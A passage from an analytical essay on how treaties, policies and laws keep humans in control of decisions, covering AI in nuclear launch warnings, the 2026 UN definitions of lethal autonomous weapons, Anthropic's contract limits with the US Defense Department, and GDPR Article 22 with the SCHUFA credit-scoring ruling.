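| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
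| Section 1638, 2024 | Taken for granted | Covered | AI welcomed | AI welcomed in planning |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | No ban on AI in targeting |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 (Bessent's account) | A human is "involved" | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |

### A 98 per cent warning with minutes to decide

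Suppose an AI warning system reports a missile attack with 98 per cent confidence. The missiles will land in minutes, and the President gives the order to retaliate.

Under the Biden–Xi wording, a human decided, so the commitment appears to hold. One could object that a leader who has one number and no way to check it doesn't control the decision in any useful sense, but the wording includes no test for control. Section 1638 is satisfied as long as people carry out the order, and Congress had encouraged the use of AI in the warning network. Bessent's version requires only that the President, or arguably anyone else, be present.

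The Senate draft is harder to apply because the word "for" is ambiguous. The President's order complies if using AI "for" a decision means letting it decide, but the warning itself is illegal if the phrase also covers supplying the main evidence. This again raises the question of the influence threshold. The committee presumably meant the narrower reading, since it did not even ban AI from choosing targets.

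The Nuclear Posture Review and the Franco-British text cover missile warnings, because a report of incoming missiles is plainly critical to informing the decision. A warning system that sent its score directly to the President's screen would breach both texts. But an officer who spent 30 seconds reading the score before passing it on would put a human in the loop, and only the word "control" in the Franco-British text gives a critic grounds to call this insufficient. The UN resolution has a similar gap, because it requires oversight of the warning system without defining oversight. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, lists that definition among the questions still to be answered.

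What an officer could usefully do in those 30 seconds depends on what the 98 per cent means. Suppose it means that the system recognises 98 per cent of real attacks and wrongly raises the alarm in 2 per cent of the harmless events it examines. If *p* is the chance, before the alarm, that such an event is an attack, then the chance after the alarm is

0.98*p* / (0.98*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

In quiet times *p* might be 1 in 10,000, and an alarm then means about a 0.5 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis *p* might be 1 in 10, and the same alarm means an 84 per cent chance. Independent confirmation from a second sensor of the same quality would raise the quiet-time figure to about 19 per cent, still far below 98. But if one AI model processes the data from both sensors, its mistakes may affect both readings, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an attack.

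The system's makers might instead mean 98 per cent to be the final probability of an attack, with all this already taken into account. Nobody could check that figure against experience, because there has never been a large missile attack. RSIS similarly notes that, with so little training data, a system can do well in simulations and still produce false positives in operation. Even if the figure were exactly right, one in fifty launch orders given at that probability would start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

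David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how, in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, saw the computer report the launch of five American missiles and rate the information as highly reliable. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles and ground radar had not confirmed them. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to inform the people who did. A rule that reserves only the launch decision for humans would therefore allow a government to replace him with software. Wordings that also cover "informing" that decision would keep a human in his post, even one who believed the computer.

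The Department of Defense mainly tries to prevent the hard case from arising. It maintains that American forces can absorb a first strike and still respond, that the country does not rely on launching under attack, and that the President would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios. This may be better protection than any wording about keeping a human "in the loop", because a President who can wait can find out whether the missiles are real. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, has even less reason to hurry. Yet the United States also keeps the ability to launch while under attack, and the hard case would arise if a President used it.

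### Perimeter and orders given in advance

The Soviet Union worried about the opposite failure, a real attack that killed the leadership before anyone could give an order. Its answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. In Hoffman's account, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officials, it worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, giving permission in advance.
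2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and seismic shocks.
3. The system checked whether communications with the leadership had failed.
4. If all three conditions held, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version with no crew, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't confirm how it works now.

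The version with a crew seems to satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, since officers decide whether to fire. (Russia is not a party to that statement, so this only tests the wording.) But the officers know almost nothing beyond the sensor readings. In Baum and Laux's terms they are a gate, because nothing launches until they act, but they have hardly any basis for refusing. The automatic version is harder to judge, because a leader who switched it on would have made a decision conditional on events that machines would later detect. None of the wordings limits how far in advance a human may decide, so a government could claim that a human had exercised control hours or days before the launch.

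Leaders can delegate a launch decision in advance to people as well as to machines. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Slotkin's stated aim of leaving the decision solely with the Commander in Chief would seem to rule out Eisenhower's arrangement, while the Biden–Xi wording allows both because it reserves the decision for humans in general rather than for one particular person.

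Hoffman reports that people who knew Perimeter defended it on the grounds that it would reduce the pressure to launch on a false alarm. A leader facing an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the sensors and the crew would not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

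The definition of AI affects which systems a ban on AI in launch decisions would cover. RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. A ban with this definition would not cover an automatic version of Perimeter built from seismic sensors and fixed logic. The Biden–Xi sentence avoids this loophole because it requires human control without naming the technology that might replace humans.

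### Why governments could agree on this line

Governments give up little by agreeing to reserve the launch decision for humans. Leaders have good reason to keep that power for themselves, and neither the United States nor China had announced any plan to give it to a machine. The two countries could affirm the principle in 2024 without dismantling anything or admitting inspectors, and both remained free to use AI in their warning and planning systems.

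United Nations votes give some support to this explanation. The resolution on the whole command apparatus passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and RSIS records that none of the nine nuclear states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to these systems. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the matter before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves.

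Breadth can't be the whole reason, though, because three of the opponents had already accepted the "informing" language in 2022. The American government had since changed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider hostility to international controls on AI. The United Nations also lists the United States among five states that opposed a milder resolution on military AI generally. France and Britain were not among those five, so their objection seems to have been specific to the nuclear text.

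No public evidence shows whether any nuclear state complies with these commitments. Governments keep the details of their command systems secret because an enemy could use them, and none of the texts provides for inspection. The ban on gas was easier to police, since a gas attack leaves casualties whom doctors can examine. A government could automate part of its launch process with a software update that satellites would not detect. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

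## Autonomous weapons: what counts as human control over force

An army at war decides to use force many times a day, and machines have made some of those decisions for decades. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980 and used by the United States and more than twenty other countries. Once its crew has switched it on, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without further instructions. A ban on machines choosing targets would prohibit the Phalanx, while a rule loose enough to allow it might also allow a drone that searches a town for people to attack. Governments have spent more than ten years looking for a rule between these two, mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 member states and restricts arms such as blinding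 lasers.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on its own government's policy. Ministers had said that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control they meant. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which can outnumber the decisions to use a weapon. For example, an officer who approves a six-hour patrol in which a drone may strike 30 vehicles may start 30 attacks with one decision. The group left governments to define what "meaningful" required.

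The US Defense Department had used different wording five months earlier, in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told the UN's expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting, and that judgment does not have to mean manual control. The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. A commander can exercise the required judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

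The department revised the directive in January 2023, and that version still appears to be in force. Sari's paper, which cites web pages consulted in August 2026, quotes it as the American definition. An AFP report in Gulf News from just before the November conference, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, also gives "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it again.

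A French admiral described the human role to AFP as "appropriate control" by a commander, which varies with the system and the situation. This is fairly close to the American formula, although France sounds stricter because it bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and permits only "partially autonomous" ones.

### Choosing a category and choosing a vehicle

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether the machine selects its own targets, but Sari points out that nobody has settled what selecting a target means. Suppose an operator tells a drone to look for vehicles of a certain shape in a certain valley, and the drone finds one and destroys it. If "selecting" includes the operator's choice of what kind of vehicle to look for, a person took part and the selection was not fully automatic. If it means only picking out the particular vehicle, the drone made the selection alone.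 A government that wanted to keep its drones outside a treaty would prefer the first reading, because these weapons are usually assumed to search for whatever their operators have told them to find.

The distinction matters in practice because Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, suggests that the operator has to complete this check before launching the weapon. Sari thinks that is impossible when the machine does the searching, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which vehicle that will be until the drone finds one. He also argues that a definition should depend mainly on how the operator and the machine divide the work, and less on the words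 that join functions such as identifying and selecting.

### Paragraph 25: what the weapon can do

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already ruled out the easiest escape. It provided that a weapon stays inside the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the versions that followed: another rolling text in June, a draft report on 7 July, new suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 on 31 August, and a revised draft report on 3 September. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. (Delegates actually finished in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.)

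EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Sari, quotes the main sentence of the adopted paragraph 25. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and do so "in a way that results in loss of life", without needing "intervention by a human being operating the system". The table compares this and other clauses with the earlier drafts. IHL stands for international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war.

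| Clause | 18 December 2025 | Drafts of June to early September 2026 | Adopted on 4 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the parts belong together | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Functionally integrated technological components" (June) | Components "operating together" |
| What the machine does | "Can identify, select, and engage a target" | The same words (June) | "Capable of" all three, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
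| The human element | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control (July) | "Control and human judgement" |
| The law that use must comply with | International law, "in particular IHL" | "Applicable international law, in particular IHL" (chair's late suggestions) | International law applicable in armed conflict, by the chair's summary |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required (July) | Not mentioned |

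The word "capable" matters most for scope. Some delegations wanted to define a system by what its makers designed it to do, or by its primary function. Hours before the adoption, the chair read out his understanding that neither counts. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He added that the group had considered the other proposals and not adopted them.

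Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone for attacking radar stations, but the drone has a second mode that lets it search for trucks. A test of designed purpose might exclude it from the definition because of the sales brochure, while a test of capability includes it because of the second mode, even if the army that bought it never uses that mode. Under a capability test, an army also cannot take a weapon outside the definition by having a soldier press "confirm" before each shot if the weapon could fire without him. That workaround would succeed against many rules about human authority.

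A capability test will inevitably cover some things that nobody worries about. Sari's objection concerns networks in which one sensor spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classifies it and a third machine fires. Earlier drafts required "functional integration", and Sari takes this to mean that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not count, for instance, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together loosely and change roles from one attack to the next. An army may therefore not know in advance which of its equipment forms the weapon, and might have to carry out a legal review of a sensor that is not a weapon.

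The chair said that the new reference to loss of life and a sub-paragraph on effects together make the definition cover any system capable of killing people, whenever somebody uses it. The reference alone seems to limit the definition to weapons meant to kill people, but the broader reading makes sense because a weapon that destroys tanks also kills their crews. If the group had defined "lethal" by intention, an army could have exempted most of its drones by calling them anti-vehicle weapons.

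### A "specific group of targets"

Paragraph 25 excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people, and delegations asked the chair what "specific group" meant. His recorded understanding is that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, as with a particular formation. The definition still covers a weapon that decides what to attack within a category. For example, "the eight tanks parked beside the bridge" is a specific group, while "any tank in this valley" is a category.

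Directive 3000.09 similarly calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. But the directive's definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, while the chair's understanding of the UN text depends on what it can do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose makers intend it only for targets an operator has selected, would be semi-autonomous under the directive and probably autonomous under the chair's understanding.

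Large groups are harder to deal with. An armoured brigade is "a particular formation" and may have several hundred vehicles spread over many kilometres. If a commander orders drones to destroy that brigade, he has determined the group, but the drones must identify which vehicles belong to it and will sometimes make mistakes. The chair's explanation sets no limit on how large or scattered a group may be. It is also only an explanation he gave at a meeting, and it may not persuade governments later. Under the paragraph itself, the definition is without prejudice to future understandings.

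### Paragraph 36: "control and human judgement"

Paragraph 36 contains the control standard. In December the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by the last week the chair had proposed "control and human judgement". "Human" plainly describes both nouns in the old order but may describe only "judgement" in the new one, so a state could argue that a timer or a geographical limit in the software supplies the control.

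Some states wanted the change for roughly this reason. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the debate. Israel said the old phrase encouraged people to think of ongoing human control over the weapon, when a person might instead exercise judgement through the system's design, the mission plan or the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgement in applying the law. By contrast, Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach the word "human" to both nouns. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one. Greece thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control, and Canada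 wanted to keep the part describing how people decide what degree of control an attack needs.

The change of order may matter less than it seemed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises the adopted report as affirming that compliance with the law requires "human control and judgment", so even a critic of the text reads "human" as applying to both control and judgment.

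The timing of human control makes more practical difference. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the radar first detects it 6 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds to notice it, identify it and decide what to do. Ireland's proposal would be much easier to apply to a drone that circles over a road for hours, giving an operator plenty of time to call it off, than to a naval gun.

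The ICRC took a position between the two. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A commander could meet that standard by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. This standard is more useful than "meaningful" or "appropriate" control because an investigator can ask whether the commander knew roughly what the weapon would hit and had set limits that kept it to that. The standard still depends on how tight the limits are. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration, and thought this was one reason states could accept them all as a minimum.

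States disagreed about whether they had to take the measures. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" turned safeguards into options, while Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations and should depend on the context. The chair presented the finished report the following week at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specified how people exercise them, and included a set of "relevant measures". Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

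### The cuts of the last week

Human Rights Watch reports that, before adopting the text, the group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It names Russia and the United States among those responsible. The group also narrowed the applicable law, which Human Rights Watch describes as a reduction from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's summary, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is slightly wider. Britain thought wording of that kind would cover all the relevant obligations, but it would be harder to use against a police force that bought the same weapons.

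Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed partly fundamental changes at the last minute. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story, reports that the United States wanted flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgment. Not all of the cuts undid three years of work. The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December text, so on those points the changes in the last week returned the draft to roughly where it had been nine months earlier. Ethical considerations and design and development did appear in the December text, so removing them took out more settled language.

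The loss of predictability also weakens the prohibition, in both the July and December drafts, on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the July draft supported this prohibition with a requirement that the weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without that requirement, a commander must still anticipate what the weapon will do, but the text does not require developers to make that possible. Without traceability, an investigator may be unable to determine whether the commander's order, the sensor or the software caused a wrong strike.

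Türkiye then said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read the word "must" throughout the text as reflecting only duties that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would not accept that protocol's rules through this text. It also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act by itself within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. The chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak on the matter, and nobody did.

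One state's statement cannot settle what a consensus text means, and silence late on the last day is weak evidence of agreement. But the ICRC also says that control over effects is not a new standard, because it believes existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Türkiye and the ICRC can therefore agree that the text adds nothing to existing law and still disagree about whether a particular drone is legal.

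### Judging by context or banning the target

Governments that resist fixed rules argue that the right amount of control depends on what the weapon is, where it operates and how fast the fighting moves, so a gun defending a ship in open sea would need less supervision than a drone over a market. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces questions the chair put to delegations about this in 2025, including whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect, for instance if a person exercised it before the machine chose its target, and which factors should determine how much control is enough, and when. Russia goes further. It sees no convincing case for any additional prohibition and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does.

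The case for judging human control by context is strong, because any fixed limit on how long a weapon operates or how large an area it covers would be wrong for some weapons. Its weakness is that the military using the weapon also judges the context, usually in secret and often in a hurry.

The ICRC would keep the contextual standard but first apply two simple limits. The first would ban the development or use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

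Its argument for the ban starts from the rule that soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Haines says machines cannot understand contextual signals the way a person does, so the risk of attacking the wrong people is very high. According to the working paper, it is difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not risk serious violations, and they are also likely to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups.

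The second limit concerns how quickly a judgement goes out of date. A civilian bus becomes a military objective when it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. If an officer approves an attack on the bus at noon and the drone finds it at two, it may be full of commuters. A tank is much less likely to change status in two hours. By allowing only targets whose status is unlikely to change quickly, the ICRC reduces how much judgement anyone has to exercise after launch.

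The December draft included a version of this limit, restricting use to "military objects", but the July draft left it out. Neither draft banned targeting people. Both limits would forbid more than they need to, since an army could not send an autonomous weapon against soldiers in a trench far from any civilian, or against a commandeered lorry full of ammunition. A designer might also try to get around the ban on targeting people by programming a drone to look for rifles and claiming that it targets objects. The ICRC's reference to a weapon "triggered by the presence" of people probably covers that drone, though a lawyer for the manufacturer would dispute it. Because the ban concerns only what the weapon looks for, it would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank and kill everyone inside.

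### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone strike in Ukraine on 6 July 2026 shows how differently these rules treat the same weapon. The drone hit a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation recounted in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), human operators directed the drone towards the station and AI then selected the specific target. Experts who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise objects by sight. They believe the software chose the propane tanks as the target.

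Whether the drone falls under paragraph 25 depends first on what it could do. If it could have found and attacked something without an operator's help, it is an autonomous weapon, whatever the operators did that day. If it could only select an object at a place the operators had already chosen, Russia could argue that they had determined a specific target, the station, and that the software only selected where to hit it. Ukraine could reply that the operators gave the drone a location and the software selected what to attack there. The chair's explanation of a "specific group" supports Ukraine's argument if the order was to attack anything of value at the station, and Russia's if the order was to attack the station itself.

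Paragraph 36 would probably have made little difference. The operators sent one drone to one place for one strike, so the area, time and number of attacks were already limited about as tightly as possible. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not apply either, because the targets were propane tanks. But its proposal to restrict targets to military objectives by nature would have prohibited the attack, because a petrol station can be a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilian objects with any weapon, so if the station had no military use, the attack was illegal even without a new definition.

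### Software that only recommends

The Geneva definition covers only systems that can complete the whole sequence up to the attack. It excludes software that proposes targets to an officer who then orders someone else to strike. As a rule about human authority, it therefore has a very high influence threshold. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason. He cited the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, in which he said American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day.

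One officer reviewing all 1,000 in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each, but 20 officers sharing the work would have had more than 14 minutes. The number alone therefore doesn't show that the review was nominal. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked AFP what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. Paragraph 36 doesn't resolve this question for this kind of software, because it applies only to weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25.

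### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

The experts' report is not binding, and the convention's members had to decide at their Review Conference in November what to do with it. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating a binding treaty at the time, including 70 members of the convention, about 55 per cent of the membership. The convention works by consensus, so this majority could not decide the matter alone. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion, and Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

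The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The Swiss president of the conference said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The two-year period is much shorter than the United States proposed, and the mandate goes further than the discussions Russia wanted, but either country can still block a treaty at the end.

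Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument remained open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had already said in March that this deadline would realistically pass without one, ThePrint reported. The ICRC effectively called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said autonomous weapons were already reaching battlefields.

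If the two years end without agreement, supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process. WGCU reports that states did this over landmines, when they grew tired of waiting and wrote the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. The same report says the United States never ratified that treaty but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. By contrast, the members of the conventional weapons treaty agreed by consensus in 1995 to ban blinding lasers.

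### A limit set by a supplier

While governments argued over wording, Anthropic tried to set firm limits by contract. It supplied its Claude AI models to the US Defense Department on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement refusing to drop either limit. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

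Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. This definition is close to the UN's and leaves the same uncertainty about what selection means. He ruled out such weapons without exception for now because he considered current AI models too unreliable, but he accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The department said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about whether to build such weapons than about who could decide, and the department did not accept that a supplier could.

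OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The contract wording it published bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends on department policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the department can revise the directive without asking OpenAI.

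## European data protection law: decisions made solely by machine

The European data protection rule on decisions made solely by machine applies according to how an organisation actually made the decision, whereas the Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do. A person's confirmation can take a decision outside the European rule if the person did enough.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier French law, from 1978, barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, but barred officials and companies only from using such a profile as their sole basis for a decision. The EU's first data protection directive,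 in 1995, applied the weaker restriction to everyone, including courts, and the GDPR kept it.

### Article 22, phrase by phrase

The regulation does not define "decision". Its preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, says a decision may include a "measure". It gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation can try to avoid the rule by calling the machine's output a score, a flag or a recommendation and claiming that somebody else made the decision later.

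The phrase "based solely on automated processing" sets the influence threshold about as high as it can go, because read literally it excludes any decision in which a person took part. Automated processing expressly includes profiling, the automatic use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether she will repay a debt.

The last part is a test of the decision's effects. In joint guidelines revised in February 2018, national data protection authorities gave cancelling a contract, refusing housing benefit and denying entry to a country as examples of legal effects. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" is harder to apply. The authorities thought it could cover decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places. They thought most targeted advertising would not qualify, but that repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people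 in financial difficulty might. The organisation itself first assesses whether a decision meets the test, and often nobody checks its assessment.

The restriction applies only when a decision meets all of these conditions, so an organisation can avoid it if just one is not met. A decision that meets them all is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

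Article 22 doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, but when it does apply, it offers human review as a remedy. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant, one by software alone and the other after a loan officer has spent ten minutes on her file. Article 22 entitles her to challenge the first refusal before a person, but not the second, even if the officer misread her income. The difference is defensible if the officer reviewed the file properly, but it also gives every bank a reason to claim that an officer did so.

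### When a human step is only a token

European data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result, the authorities still count the decision as solely automated. A decision falls outside the rule only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the authorities' earlier joint body, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018.

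This reading turns the influence threshold into a control standard, which depends on what the people involved could do and what they looked at, not just on how many there were. The welfare clerk who confirms fraud flags at 20 seconds each may have the authority to reverse them, but she can't consider all the relevant data in that time, so the agency's decisions would probably remain under Article 22. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and they set no minimum review time or rate of disagreement.

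A regulator might check how often reviewers overrule the software, but this evidence is weaker than it seems when there are few cases. Suppose 2 per cent of a lender's automated refusals are wrong and a conscientious reviewer catches half of the mistakes, so she overturns 1 refusal in 100. The chance that she overturns none of *n* refusals is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 per cent for 100 refusals and 0.7 per cent for 500. A run of 100 confirmations would therefore not distinguish her from a colleague who never opens a file, although a run of 500 would come close. A person challenging a decision usually has only one file, and the organisation holds the logs needed to calculate the rate.

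### SCHUFA: a score that was already a decision

The word "solely" is harder to apply when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that a consumer will meet future payments by placing her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did. It supplies the score to banks and other companies.

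A lender refused a loan to an applicant whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret as business information. It also argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

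The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a decision that falls under Article 22. The judges saw that if SCHUFA was right and the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information. The lender might owe it, but could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

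The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, and the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability can be one.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it was profiling.
3. The score affected OQ at least significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

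The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection and let organisations circumvent Article 22.

The ruling closed that gap. A loan officer's signature on the refusal is no longer enough to avoid Article 22, because the machine may have made the relevant decision before the file reached her. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind in principle, whether or not the person objects, so the agency needs one of the three grounds for its scoring. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a provision of German law on scoring could supply one, but it seriously doubted whether that provision was compatible with EU law, a question the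 Court of Justice left to it.

In a later case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in case C-203/22, that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. Because the sum was small, the case also suggests that "similarly significantly" does not require a ruinous loss.

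### How much reliance is strong reliance?

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. "Almost all cases" was a finding about OQ's situation, and the Court left open whether weaker reliance would be enough. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded the score as important but usually not decisive on its own. If that is true of a particular lender, the score SCHUFA sends it may not count as a decision.

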